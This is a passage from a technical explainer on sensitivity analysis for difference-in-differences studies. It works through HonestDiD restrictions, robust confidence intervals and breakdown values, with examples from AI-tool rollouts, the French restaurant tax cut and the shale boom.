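Corpus and colleagues chose Australia as the control because its earlier trends were similar enough to those in the treated countries. They left out New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late, because the trends there were not similar enough. They then ran a slope test and found no significant difference between Australia and the treated countries on any main outcome. They also found no significant effects when they tested a placebo rollout in October 2022.

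These results would be stronger evidence if the researchers had chosen Australia without looking at its trends. Suppose all three candidates were drifting away from the treated countries, and a test had a 50% chance of catching each one. If the test results were independent, it would catch all three only 12.5% of the time, so researchers who accept any country that passes would find an apparently suitable control 87.5% of the time. The placebo test does not solve this, because it uses the same earlier months that led to the choice of Australia. A better check would be to choose the country using data from 2022 and then test it on the first three months of 2023.

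Other reasons to choose Australia did not depend on the test. The site had long worked much the same way there as in the treated countries, and the paper attributes the later release, which two Change.org employees confirmed, to internal logistics. Similar earlier trends may therefore reflect a real similarity between the countries.

How much the choice matters depends on the outcome. For a difference in trends to explain the whole increase in length, petitions in the treated countries would have had to grow by about 0.84 words a week relative to Australia's even without the tool. That growth would have added about 54 words over the earlier 65 weeks, half the length of a typical petition, and would have been hard to miss. The language in Australia also changed when the tool arrived there. The share of petition titles containing "implement" rose from under 1% to 4–5% in each country, in October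 where the tool came first and around December in Australia. A difference in trends unrelated to the tool could not easily explain that timing.

The results for comments are much less secure. Australia had only about 200 petitions a week in the data, and roughly 35% of petitions received a comment, so chance alone would typically move its weekly share by about 3.4 percentage points. With 65 weeks of data, a slope test would detect a drift of about 0.06 points a week 80% of the time. But the middle of the eleven-week period came 64 weeks after the middle of the earlier one, so a drift of that size would bias the estimate by 4 points, more than the estimated fall of 2.5. Passing the test therefore does not rule out that the tool increased comments slightly or reduced them by more than the estimate suggests.

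In a further check, Corpus and colleagues brought back New Zealand and India and compared each treated country with a weighted mix of all three late-release countries. The results were similar in direction and size. This makes it less likely that something specific to Australia drove the findings, but the weights were again chosen to match past data.

None of these checks covers changes that began after the earlier period. Before April 2023, the researchers' detection software flagged about 11% of petitions as written by AI. By mid-December it flagged 27.7% of those in Australia, where Change.org's own tool was still unavailable. Corpus and colleagues assume that people in the treated countries would have turned to outside tools such as ChatGPT at the same rate. Similar use before the rollout supports that assumption, but nobody can observe how many people in those countries would have used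 outside tools without Change.org's.

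## How HonestDiD bounds an effect when trends may differ

A researcher can ask how far the groups' trends might have differed after a rollout without the product, and which effects of the product would still fit the data, instead of testing whether the trends differed beforehand. Manski and Pepper (2018) took this approach in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, a study of US gun laws whose effects dozens of earlier studies had failed to settle. They assumed limits on how much crime rates could have varied between states and over time without the laws, and based some of these limits on the largest divergence before the laws took effect.

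*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) extended the idea to event studies in general and added confidence intervals. The method is usually called HonestDiD, after its software, which runs in R and Stata.

### From a limit on trends to a range of effects

Rambachan and Roth split each event-study coefficient into two parts:

$$\beta_k = \tau_k + \delta_k$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the average effect on the treated in period $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the differential trend accumulated between period 0 and period $k$. If nobody anticipates the product, it has no effect before the rollout, so the coefficients from that period show only the differential trend. After the rollout, we observe only the sum of the effect and the differential trend. A coefficient of 0.05 could be an effect of 0.05 and no differential trend, an effect of zero and a differential trend of 0.05,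 or an effect of 0.15 and a differential trend of −0.10.

If we don't restrict the trend, any effect is possible. Assuming parallel trends sets $\delta_k$ to zero after the rollout and leaves only one possible effect. If we instead assume that $\delta_1$ lies between −0.03 and 0.03, the effect lies between 0.02 and 0.08. Economists call bounding an effect this way partial identification. More users or more detailed records would not narrow the range, because its width comes from our ignorance of the trend and not from chance.

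In general, the range for period $k$ is:

$$\left[\; \beta_k - \max \delta_k, \;\; \beta_k - \min \delta_k \;\right]$$

HonestDiD takes the maximum and minimum over all differential trends that satisfy the chosen restriction and match the coefficients observed before the rollout. For an average effect over several periods, the same formula uses the average coefficient and the average differential trend. The ranges in the examples below don't include sampling error, which would widen them.

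### Limiting the size of each later step

The relative-magnitudes restriction compares the steps in the differential trend from one period to the next. No step after the rollout may be larger than $\bar{M}$ times the largest step before it:

$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \;\le\; \bar{M} \times \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s| \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

Suppose an event study gives these coefficients:

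| Period | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The two earlier steps are −0.03 and +0.01, so the larger in absolute value is 0.03. With M̄ = 1, the differential trend can move by up to 0.03 in either direction in period 1 and by up to another 0.03 in period 2. The effect is therefore between 0.02 and 0.08 in period 1, and between 0 and 0.12 in period 2. Averaged over the two periods, the coefficient is 0.055 and the differential trend is at most (0.03 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.045, so the average effect is between 0.01 and 0.10.

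This restriction suits confounders that arrive as separate shocks. Rambachan and Roth apply it to a July 2009 tax cut for French restaurants. An earlier study had evaluated the cut by comparing restaurants' profits with those of other service firms. Demand for restaurant meals can change unevenly from year to year, so Rambachan and Roth assume only that shocks after the cut were not much larger than those before it. Even this assumption could fail, because the deep recession of 2009 may have caused larger shocks.

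Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan chose the same restriction for their study of AI Overviews. Several of their pre-release coefficients differ significantly from zero, but they mostly fluctuate around it instead of drifting steadily downwards, so a limit based on month-to-month changes suits the data.

#### What M̄ = 1 assumes

Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when a study has about as many periods before the rollout as after it. The balance matters because the maximum of a larger number of steps tends to be larger. If all steps are independent draws from the same distribution, the largest step in a study with two earlier steps and twelve later ones has a 12/14 (86%) chance of coming after the rollout. With equal numbers of earlier and later steps, the chance is still 50%. Even when the largest step comes after the rollout, the range can contain the true effect, because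 it allows every later step to be as large as permitted and in the same direction, which independent shocks would rarely produce.

A single unusual month can also set the limit for the whole study. Adding older data can raise the largest earlier step but never lower it, so for a given M̄ a longer history can widen the range but not narrow it. *Beyond Pretrends* (Leavitt, 2026) generalises the restriction so that researchers can use a weighted average of the earlier steps instead of the maximum. In the example, the average size is 0.02, and the range for period 1 shrinks to 0.03–0.07. But using the average is a stricter assumption when M̄ is 1, because one of the two observed steps was larger than 0.02.

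The steps are only comparable if every coefficient uses the same reference period. HonestDiD's code for the `did` package therefore stops with an error unless the researcher switches from the package's default to the universal base period. It also requires consecutive periods. If a plot leaves out the month before adoption, as the Cursor plot does, one of the steps would cover two months.

### Limiting changes in slope

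The smoothness restriction limits how much the slope of the differential trend can change between consecutive periods:

$$\big|(\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t) - (\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})\big| \;\le\; M \quad \text{for every } t$$

If M is zero, the differential trend is a straight line, and the researcher extends the earlier line past the rollout. A larger M lets the trend bend. This restriction suits confounders that change gradually, such as an ageing workforce or a slow shift of customers from one kind of firm to another.

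Suppose the treated group's outcome has been rising by 0.02 a period more than the control group's, and the product adds 0.05. The coefficients for periods −2 to 2 are −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.07 and 0.09. With M = 0, extending the earlier trend in a straight line and subtracting it gives the correct effect of 0.05 in both later periods. The relative-magnitudes restriction with M̄ = 1 gives 0.05 to 0.09 in period 1 and 0.05 to 0.13 in period 2. The true effect is at the lower end of both ranges because the restriction allows a fall of 0.02 a period as well as a continuation of the earlier rise.

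The zigzag in the earlier example is much harder to reconcile with a smooth trend. Its slope changed by 0.04, from −0.03 to +0.01. Since the restriction applies before the rollout as well as after it, any M below 0.04 contradicts the data. With M = 0.04, the slope between periods 0 and 1 can be anything from 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The effect in period 1 is therefore between 0 and 0.08. The slope can change by another 0.04 before period 2, so $\delta_2$ can be as low as −0.03 − 0.07 = −0.10 or as high as 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. The effect in period 2 is therefore between −0.08 and 0.16.

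The line through periods −1 and 0 reaches 0.01 in period 1, so the middle of the range for that period is 0.04 rather than the estimated 0.05. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) explains that an interval under the smoothness restriction shifts to the trend-adjusted value rather than only widening around the original estimate.

Accounting for an existing trend can reverse a study's conclusion. Rambachan and Roth re-examined research on US laws that made school districts bargain with teachers' unions, where the main worry was slow changes in labour supply. The conventional estimate was that these laws reduced employment among women who had attended school under them. But women's employment in the affected states was already falling relative to other states before the laws. When Rambachan and Roth extended that decline in a straight line, employment 15 years after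 the laws was above the line, so the estimated effect became positive.

#### Choosing M

While M̄ is a ratio, M has the same units as the outcome, so a value such as 0.01 can be strict in one study and loose in another. Rambachan and Roth judged the size of M in the school study by comparing it with the effect of teaching quality on employment. Other research had found that a large improvement in teaching, of one standard deviation, raises adult employment by 0.4 percentage points. An M of 0.01 percentage points therefore allows the slope to change each year by up to a fortieth of that effect.

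A study of customer-support agents could use their normal rate of learning in the same way. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, agents without the assistant improved by about 0.08 chats an hour each month. Setting M to 0.01 would allow the difference in monthly improvement between the two groups to change by up to about an eighth of that rate from one month to the next.

### Combining restrictions and fixing the direction of the bias

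Researchers who expect a fairly smooth trend may have no outside evidence for a value of M. They can instead limit each later change in slope to M̄ times the largest earlier one:

$$\big|(\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t) - (\delta_t - \delta_{t-1})\big| \;\le\; \bar{M} \times \max_{s<0} \big|(\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s) - (\delta_s - \delta_{s-1})\big| \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

In the zigzag example, the largest earlier change in slope is 0.04, so M̄ = 1 gives the same ranges as the smoothness restriction with M = 0.04. Setting M̄ = 0.5 allows later changes of only 0.02. The earlier coefficients violate the ordinary smoothness restriction at M = 0.02, but the combined version allows this limit because it restricts only changes in slope from the rollout onwards.

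Sometimes researchers also know the direction of the bias. A company might give one team an AI assistant and, in the same month, a new bonus for fast work. The bonus should raise that team's output, so the differential trend after the rollout should be positive or zero. Adding this assumption to the relative-magnitudes restriction rules out the possibility that the estimate is too low.

| Restriction | Effect in period 1 | Effect in period 2 | Average effect |
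|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Relative magnitudes, M̄ = 1 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Relative magnitudes, M̄ = 1, bias not negative | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.055 |
| Smoothness, M = 0.04 | 0 to 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| Combined, M̄ = 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.08 |

Knowing that the bias is positive lowers the top of each range but not the bottom, so it doesn't help show that the assistant works. Knowing that the bias is negative would help a great deal, because it would put the effect in period 1 between 0.05 and 0.08.

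Rambachan and Roth also describe a monotonicity restriction, under which the differential trend only rises or only falls. This restriction suits a long-running divergence that the rollout is unlikely to have stopped. It cannot hold in the zigzag example, where the earlier coefficients fall and then rise.

### Why the type of confounder matters

A restriction that suits one confounder can give bounds that exclude the true effect under another. In the earlier example, merchants adopt an AI tool after a dip from 100,000 yuan a month to 80,000 in period 0, and would have recovered to 90,000 in period 1 anyway. If the tool has no effect, the coefficients relative to period 0 are 20,000 for periods −2 and −1, and 10,000 for period 1.

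The largest earlier step is the fall of 20,000. Relative magnitudes with M̄ = 1 gives a range from −10,000 to 30,000, which includes the true effect of zero. Under the smoothness restriction, M must be at least 20,000 to fit the sudden fall. At that minimum, the restriction projects the fall forwards and allows a differential trend in period 1 of between −40,000 and 0, although the true one is +10,000. The resulting range for the effect is 10,000 to 50,000, which excludes zero and wrongly implies that the tool raises sales.

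A researcher who suspects a temporary dip can write a restriction for it, because Rambachan and Roth's method accepts any set of limits expressed as linear inequalities, or a combination of several such sets. For example, if the rebound is positive but no larger than the fall, the effect is between −10,000 and 10,000.

In *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, Fenaroli (2026) justifies M̄ = 1 with a similar story. In her model, an administrator assigns workers to training because their earnings were low in period −1, and a share ρ of any temporary shortfall carries over to the next period. The differential trend's step between periods 0 and 1 is then exactly ρ times its step between periods −1 and 0. Since ρ is below 1, the later step is smaller. This supports M̄ = 1 when adoption follows a temporary dip, but not when a merchant adopts at the start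 of an expansion.

The smoothness restriction can also fail to distinguish an effect that builds gradually from a change in trend. Suppose agents learn to use an assistant slowly, so that it adds 0.01 chats an hour in period 1, 0.03 in period 2 and 0.06 in period 3, and the earlier coefficients are all zero. The slope rises by 0.01 each period. With M = 0.01, a bending trend could produce the same coefficients, so the range includes zero in every period, however long the study runs. The relative magnitudes restriction gives exactly the true effects here, because the earlier steps were zero and it therefore allows no divergence in trends after launch. If the trends did diverge after launch, its estimates would be wrong.

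### When small earlier steps are misleading

If the earlier coefficients are all zero, the relative-magnitudes restriction allows no differential trend, whatever the value of M̄. The range shrinks to the original estimate, and the analysis assumes that no confounder arrived with the rollout. Manski and Pepper's approach avoids this when researchers set a limit in the outcome's own units, such as 0.1 chats an hour, but they then must justify the number.

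#### A break in the control group's trend

Leavitt argues that researchers should also look at what the control group did after the rollout. Suppose two support teams each improve by 0.1 chats an hour in every period before one of them gets an assistant. In period 1, the team with the assistant improves by 0.1, while the other team falls by 0.3. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 0.4, and relative magnitudes gives exactly 0.4 for every M̄. But the team with the assistant improved at the same rate as before, so if its own past is the better guide to what would have happened without the assistant, the assistant had no effect.

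Leavitt therefore bases the limit on the largest disagreement between the control group's change and other reasonable predictions, such as the treated group's own earlier changes. Here the predictions are −0.3 and +0.1, so they differ by 0.4, and allowing a differential trend of that size gives a range from 0 to 0.8. The original estimate would still be right if the control team's fall was due to a shock that would have hit both teams. The range is wider because the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

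#### Cohorts whose trends cancel out

In a staggered rollout, the pooled coefficients before access average over cohorts whose trends may have differed in opposite directions from the controls'. Suppose one cohort was gaining 0.05 a period on the controls and another of equal size was losing 0.05. The pooled coefficients before access are then zero. If only the first cohort's drift continues after access, the pooled estimate for period 1 is 0.025 too high, and the relative magnitudes restriction does not allow for this bias.

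Arora and Chand (2026), in *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences*, found a case of this in research on the American shale boom. A relative-magnitudes analysis of all the affected counties supported a rise in house prices of 6.7 log points, or about 7%. When they excluded counties where drilling began during the housing boom of the mid-2000s, the effect was essentially zero. This second result covers only the remaining counties. Choosing cohorts because their earlier trends look flat also brings back pre-test bias, which Arora and Chand correct for in their confidence intervals.

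#### Anticipation that hides a drift

The method also assumes no anticipation. In the earlier example where time lost to training hid a drift of 0.1 chats an hour per period, the last step before the rollout appears to be zero. If that is the only pre-rollout step, the relative magnitudes restriction returns the original estimate, which is 0.2 chats an hour too high.

Fenaroli's method also lets researchers put limits on anticipation. If training could have changed the team's output in period 0 by between −0.1 and 0, the hidden step in the trend could have been between 0 and 0.1. With M̄ = 1, the effect in period 1 lies between 0.2 below the estimate and the estimate. The true effect is at the bottom of that range.

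### How the range widens with time

The differential trend in period $k$ is the sum of all the steps since the rollout. If $B$ is the largest step that relative magnitudes permits, the total after $k$ periods can be as large as $kB$. For the average effect over the first $T$ periods, the possible bias is:

$$\frac{B + 2B + \dots + TB}{T} = \frac{T+1}{2}\,B$$

Under the smoothness restriction, we measure the deviation from the line that extends the last slope before the rollout. The slope can differ from that line's by $M$ in the first period, $2M$ in the second and $kM$ in the $k$-th. The deviation after $k$ periods is the sum of these differences:

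$$M + 2M + \dots + kM = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}\,M$$

Averaging this over the first $T$ periods gives $(T+1)(T+2)/6$ times $M$. The table shows how quickly the allowances grow.

| Periods since rollout | Relative magnitudes, that period (× B) | Relative magnitudes, average so far (× B) | Smoothness, that period (× M) | Smoothness, average so far (× M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
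| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.5 | 36 | 15 |
| 12 | 12 | 6.5 | 78 | 30.3 |

Suppose an assistant adds a constant 0.30 chats an hour, there was no trend before the rollout to extend, and $B$ is 0.03. The range for a single period's effect excludes zero through period 9, and the range for the average effect excludes zero in studies of up to 18 periods. With a smoothness limit of M = 0.01 instead, the range for a single period includes zero by period 8.

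For the French tax cut, the interval for the average effect over four years was about twice as wide as the interval for the first year. With M̄ = 1, the four-year interval included zero, but the first-year interval did not. In the school study, an M of 0.01 percentage points allows the trend to be more than one percentage point away from the line after 15 years. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the average effect of AI Overviews over eight months, so M̄ = 1 allows a bias of up to 4.5 times the largest monthly step before the release.

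HonestDiD bounds the effect in the first period after the rollout by default, but researchers can use the `l_vec` option to choose a different effect. The allowance for a differential trend is smallest in the first period, so a result that holds then may not hold six months later. For AI products, later periods are often more interesting because users are still learning to use the product in the first one.

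### Weekly and monthly data

Counting in weeks instead of months increases the number of steps, but whether this changes the allowed divergence depends on how the groups diverge. If the treated group gains a steady 0.01 a week on the control group, relative magnitudes with M̄ = 1 allows a divergence of up to 24 × 0.01 = 0.24 after 24 weekly periods. With six four-week periods, each step is 0.04, so the allowance is still 6 × 0.04 = 0.24.

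If the gap instead fluctuates around a constant level, with an independent shock each week, the choice between weekly and four-weekly periods matters a great deal. Averaging over four weeks halves the typical size of the shocks, so weekly steps are about twice as large as four-weekly ones. There are also four times as many weekly steps after the rollout, so by the end the weekly allowance is about eight times the four-weekly one, although both describe the same events. The weekly range is so wide because it allows for 24 large steps in the same direction, even though each shock lasts only a week.

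The smoothness restriction is even more sensitive to period length. An M of 0.01 allows a deviation of 24 × 25 / 2 × 0.01 = 3.00 after 24 weekly periods, but only 6 × 7 / 2 × 0.01 = 0.21 after six four-weekly periods. For a trend that bends steadily, the weekly M should be about a sixteenth of the four-weekly M, because the change in slope from one period to the next grows with the square of the period length. If weekly shocks are independent, however, weekly data need an M about twice as large to accommodate the pre-treatment fluctuations, and the deviation allowed after 24 weeks is then about 29 times as large as with four-weekly data.

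Longer periods are therefore usually better when weekly movements are short-lived, as with web traffic or a single team's output. One period should begin on the rollout date, so that none mixes weeks with and without the product. But merging weeks leaves less history for setting the limit. Twelve weeks of earlier data give eleven weekly steps but only two four-weekly ones, and two steps may easily miss the kind of shock that will occur in a later month. Researchers should choose the period length before they see the results, because they can move the range in the direction they want by trying several.

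## Robust confidence intervals and breakdown values

The ranges in the previous section treat the event-study coefficients as exact. In real data, both the post-rollout coefficient and the earlier coefficients that set the limit on the differential trend contain sampling error. A robust confidence interval allows for this error and for every trend the chosen restriction permits.

Rambachan and Roth construct intervals that contain the true effect in at least 95% of samples for any trend the restriction permits. Like most confidence intervals, these require a large sample and good estimates of the standard errors. If the real trend violates the restriction, the interval can miss the true effect far more often, and the output won't show that this has happened.

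### Fixed-length intervals for smooth trends

For the smoothness restriction, Rambachan and Roth recommend a fixed-length confidence interval, whose width depends on M and the standard errors but not on the estimated coefficients. To estimate the effect in period 1, the method subtracts a weighted average of the earlier steps from that period's coefficient:

$$\hat{\tau}_1 = \hat{\beta}_1 - \sum_{s \le 0} w_s \,(\hat{\beta}_s - \hat{\beta}_{s-1}), \qquad \sum_{s \le 0} w_s = 1$$

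The weighted average predicts how much the gap between the groups would have changed from period 0 to period 1 without the product. The most recent step is the best predictor if the trend is changing, but averaging several steps can reduce the noise. Suppose the gap between two support teams has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 chats an hour, independent from one period to the next.

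| Earlier steps used | Standard error | Largest possible bias | Interval if M = 0.01 | Interval if M = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.049 | M | ±0.098 | ±0.131 |
| Average of last two | 0.037 | 1.5 × M | ±0.079 | ±0.137 |

Averaging two steps gives the shorter interval with the smaller M, but with the larger M the extra bias outweighs the reduction in noise. The software searches over all possible weights for the shortest interval.

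If the bias could be as large as one standard error, the fixed-length interval extends 2.65 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. This is less than 1.96 + 1 because an upward bias makes a large downward error very unlikely. If the differential trend really is a straight line, no interval with the same guarantee can be more than 28% shorter on average.

Fixed-length intervals don't work for relative magnitudes, because the permitted divergence depends on the earlier steps. Those steps could be any size, so an interval whose length didn't depend on the data would have to be infinitely long. Another limitation is that assuming a direction for the bias doesn't change the length of a fixed-length interval.

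### Hybrid intervals for relative magnitudes

For relative magnitudes and most other restrictions, the software tests one possible effect at a time:

1. Take a candidate effect, such as zero, and subtract it from the coefficient. What remains is the differential trend that the candidate implies.
2. Measure how far that trend breaks the restriction at its worst point, in standard errors. With an earlier step of 0.02, a coefficient of 0.10 and M̄ = 1, an effect of zero implies a step of 0.10, which is 0.08 over the limit.
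3. Reject the candidate if the excess is too large to be chance.
4. Repeat for other candidates. The interval consists of those that survive.

The test has two versions. In the conditional version, the cut-off in step 3 depends on how close the second-worst violation is to the worst. This version works well when one limit clearly matters most, but it can miss large violations when two limits are nearly tied. The hybrid version first applies a strict test, at the 0.5% level, whose cut-off does not depend on the second-worst violation, and then uses the conditional test with the rest of the 5% error rate. Rambachan and Roth found little difference between the two in simulations, but recommend the hybrid.

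Under relative magnitudes, it is uncertain which earlier step was the largest. The software therefore repeats the procedure for each earlier step, in both directions, and includes in the interval every effect that at least one run does not reject. This preserves the coverage guarantee but can make the interval wider than necessary.

The simulations used the standard errors and correlations from the 12 published papers in Roth's review of pre-trend tests. Under the smoothness restriction with M = 0, the hybrid interval was about twice the theoretical minimum length, so the fixed-length interval is the better choice there. As M grew relative to the standard errors, both intervals came close to the minimum length.

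The two types of interval also differ in which periods M covers. Liu (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored HonestDiD*, explains that by default the fixed-length interval limits slope changes both before and after the rollout, while the hybrid interval limits them only from the rollout onwards. In the earlier zigzag example, the slope changed by 0.04 before the rollout. A researcher who chose M = 0.01 could still get a fixed-length interval, perhaps a narrow one, even though the data contradict its assumption.

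### Noisy earlier periods

Noise can help a study pass a pre-trend test, but it widens a robust confidence interval and so weakens support for the finding. Suppose two studies each have one earlier step and estimate it at 0.010, but with different precision.

| | Precise study | Noisy study |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated earlier step | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Standard error | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Pre-trend test | Fails (2.0 standard errors from zero) | Passes (0.5 standard errors from zero) |
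| Upper end of the step's 95% interval | 0.020 | 0.049 |

With M̄ = 1, the true differential trend in period 1 could be as large as the true earlier step. In the noisy study, that step could plausibly be 0.049, so a difference in trends could explain the entire estimated effect of 0.04. The precise study could largely rule that out, even though it fails the pre-trend test. The hybrid interval uses a more refined calculation, but noise affects it in the same way.

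A robust interval may therefore be wide because the researchers have too little data from before the rollout to rule out different trends between the groups, so a wide interval is not evidence that the trends differed.

### Breakdown values

The breakdown value is the largest M̄ or M at which the robust interval still excludes zero. Researchers find it by calculating the interval for a series of values of M̄ or M. The *HonestDiD* documentation shows this calculation for the effect of the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, on the share of low-income childless adults with insurance.

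| M̄ | Robust 95% interval for 2014, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.7 to 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 to 8.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 to 8.8 |

The documentation gives the breakdown value as 2, but the interval at 2 includes zero. Interpolating between the last two rows gives a breakdown value of about 1.9.

The documentation also gives a breakdown value of about 0.03 percentage points for the smoothness restriction, but the units are wrong. The data record insurance as a share between 0 and 1, so 0.03 means 3 percentage points, and interpolation gives a value closer to 2.3. The mistake matters because a trend that bends by 2.3 points a year would be hard to overlook, while a bend of 0.03 points would be almost imperceptible.

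A reported breakdown value is a cautious estimate. If the range of possible effects would first reach zero at M̄ = 3 with perfect data, the robust interval at M̄ = 3 includes zero in at least 95% of samples. The reported breakdown value is therefore above 3 in at most 5% of samples, but noise can easily put it well below 3.

#### The French tax cut

The French tax cut from the previous section lowered value-added tax in sit-down restaurants from 19.6% to 5.5%. Restaurants' profits had diverged from those of other service firms between 2006 and 2007, so the study that Rambachan and Roth reanalysed would have failed a pre-trend test (p < 0.01). But the change after the tax cut looked larger than any earlier one. With M̄ = 1, the robust interval for the effect on profits in 2009 runs from 0.07 to 0.31 in logs, an increase of 7% to 36%. The breakdown value is about 2.

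The first-year result could be explained away only if restaurants had experienced a shock, positive or negative, about twice as large as the largest one in the earlier data. The recession makes a shock of that size plausible, but the breakdown value does not measure how likely it is.

### Is M̄ = 1 a natural benchmark?

Even in a study with similar numbers of periods before and after the rollout, M̄ = 1 should not be the threshold for calling a result robust, because the later shocks may be unusually large, as they may have been in France in 2009.

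AI rollouts often coincide with other, similar changes. If stronger public chatbots appeared in the same months as a company's assistant, the pre-launch changes in the gap between the groups come from a time when employees had no such substitute. Those changes may be a poor guide to how far the groups could diverge once some employees started using the chatbots. On the other hand, a breakdown value below 1 may only mean that the earlier data were noisy.

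#### Why we cannot rank studies by their breakdown values

Take the earlier example of an assistant that adds a constant 0.30 chats an hour, with a largest monthly step of 0.03 before the rollout. Ignoring sampling error, the breakdown values are:

| Effect of interest | Breakdown value of M̄ |
|---|---|
| First month | 10 |
| Average over four months | 4 |
| Average over twelve months | 1.5 |

All three describe the same product and data. The breakdown value falls because the groups have more time to diverge. A study that reports only the first month will look more robust than one that follows users for a year, even if the longer study is better.

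The breakdown value also depends on the length of the periods. In the earlier example of independent weekly shocks, a breakdown value of 4 for the final four-week period would fall to about 0.5 if the researcher had used weekly periods instead.

Converting the breakdown value into the outcome's units allows a fairer comparison. For the twelve-month average, it corresponds to one team gaining about 0.046 chats an hour on the other each month, or 0.55 by the end of the year, for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A manager can judge whether that is believable much more easily than whether "M̄ = 1.5" is.

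#### Justifying M

Researchers can justify M by asking what kind of confounder would bend the trend as much as the breakdown value requires. In the study of teachers' unions, Rambachan and Roth found a breakdown value of about 0.01 percentage points for men's employment. A bend that small is plausible when judged against the effect of teaching quality, as in the previous section, so the finding is fragile.

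Applying the same M to related results is another check. If M is below 0.01, the laws reduced men's employment and raised women's. If M is 0.01 or more, neither effect is distinguishable from zero. A researcher who accepts the result for men therefore has to explain the opposite result for women, or argue that men's trends were smoother than women's.

### Inputs to the software

*HonestDiD* takes the event-study coefficients and their covariance matrix as inputs, so if either is wrong, its results can look precise but be misleading.

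The matrix must include the covariances between coefficients as well as the variances. In the example with two support teams, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.028, but all of them share the random error in period 0. The fixed-length estimate that uses only the last step has a standard error of 0.049. A researcher who took the standard errors from a published plot and set the covariances to zero would get only 0.040. This shortcut can also make a standard error too large. It gives 0.040 for the step from period −2 to period −1, where the correct value is 0.028 because the shared error cancels. The matrix should also use the right clustering, since the software cannot correct it.

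All the coefficients must have the same reference period. The researcher leaves out that period's own coefficient and any coefficients on control variables, along with their rows and columns in the covariance matrix. The researcher also enters how many coefficients come before the rollout and how many come after. If this boundary were off by one period, the software would treat a real effect as a pre-trend, or a pre-trend as an effect.

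Finally, the researcher has to choose the effect of interest. The default is the effect in the first period with the product. If there are two periods with the product, setting `l_vec = c(0.5, 0.5)` gives the average effect across them. Studies of AI products often report an average over many months as their main result, so a sensitivity analysis that kept the default would cover a different claim, usually one that is easier to defend. The `did` package numbers the first period with the product 0, so its `e = 0` is period 1 here.

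### When pooled cohorts hide the problem

In a staggered rollout, researchers usually apply the method to coefficients that pool all the cohorts, and the cohorts' earlier trends can cancel out in these pooled coefficients. In the shale-boom study by Arora and Chand, the pooled estimate for house prices was 6.7 log points, with a conventional interval of 5.1 to 8.4. At M̄ = 1, the robust interval was 1.0 to 13.3. The breakdown value was 1.2, so the finding would have counted as robust under a threshold of M̄ = 1.

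The pooled coefficients before the boom were all under one log point, but the coefficients for some individual cohorts reached 11. Those cohorts were a minority and their prices rose at different times relative to the start of production, so the pooled average was nearly flat. The limit in the relative-magnitudes restriction was based on that average.

Arora and Chand next kept only the cohorts whose earlier coefficients all stayed within about three log points of zero. Three of the nine remained, those from 2003 to 2005, and their estimated effect was −0.2 log points. After allowing for this selection and for a later divergence of up to three log points, they obtained an interval of −7.3 to 6.3.

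This is good evidence against treating 6.7 as a robust effect for all counties, but weaker evidence that the boom had no effect. The interval is wide and only narrowly excludes the pooled estimate. Four cohorts were within about one standard error of the cut-off, so slightly different data could have changed which ones remained. Prices in the excluded counties may also have risen partly because of the boom. Arora and Chand calculate that their preference for the smaller group holds unless real differences in effects account for more than 3.3 of the 6.9 points between the two estimates.

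The smoothness restriction would have given a warning in this case. The pooled result disappeared once the slope was allowed to change by 0.1 log points a year, and the pooled trend before the boom had already bent by about 0.5. But the restriction could not show which cohorts were responsible.

### Applying the limits to each cohort

Liu keeps all the cohorts but limits each one's differential trend separately. This addresses two changes in which groups are compared, both visible in data on US minimum wages and teenage employment from 2001 to 2007. The data contain 100 counties whose states raised the minimum wage in 2004, 223 in 2006, 584 in 2007 and 1,377 where it never rose.

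The treated counties behind the pooled coefficients change from period to period. The 2007 cohort has 64% to 100% of the weight in every period before the increase, but the data contain only one year after its own increase. The coefficients for the third and fourth years come entirely from the 2004 cohort. A limit based on the pooled earlier steps therefore applies mostly the 2007 cohort's history to the 2004 cohort's later coefficients.

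This can create a bend in the pooled trend even when each cohort's trend is straight. Suppose two equal cohorts drift away from the controls linearly, one by +0.02 a period and the other by −0.02. Their average is zero in every period that includes both. If the data for the second cohort end after period 1, the pooled differential trend jumps from 0 to 0.04 in period 2. M = 0 is then wrong for the pooled trend even though it is correct for each cohort, and the relative-magnitudes restriction would allow no divergence.

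The control group also changes if it includes counties that have not yet raised their minimum wage. The 2004 cohort has 2,184 control counties at first, 1,961 in 2006 and 1,377 in 2007.

#### A fixed comparison for each cohort

Liu solves this by comparing each cohort with a fixed group, all the units that were still untreated when that cohort was first treated. The *block bias* (Δ) is how much more the cohort's outcome would have changed than this group's if no unit had been treated. Researchers can estimate it for the periods before treatment and use each cohort's own history to bound it afterwards.

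The method then converts these limits into limits on the bias of the actual estimates. With the imputation estimator, the bias for the 2004 cohort in the year 2007 is:

$$\delta_{2004} = \Delta_{2004} + 0.102\,\Delta_{2006} + 0.298\,\Delta_{2007}$$

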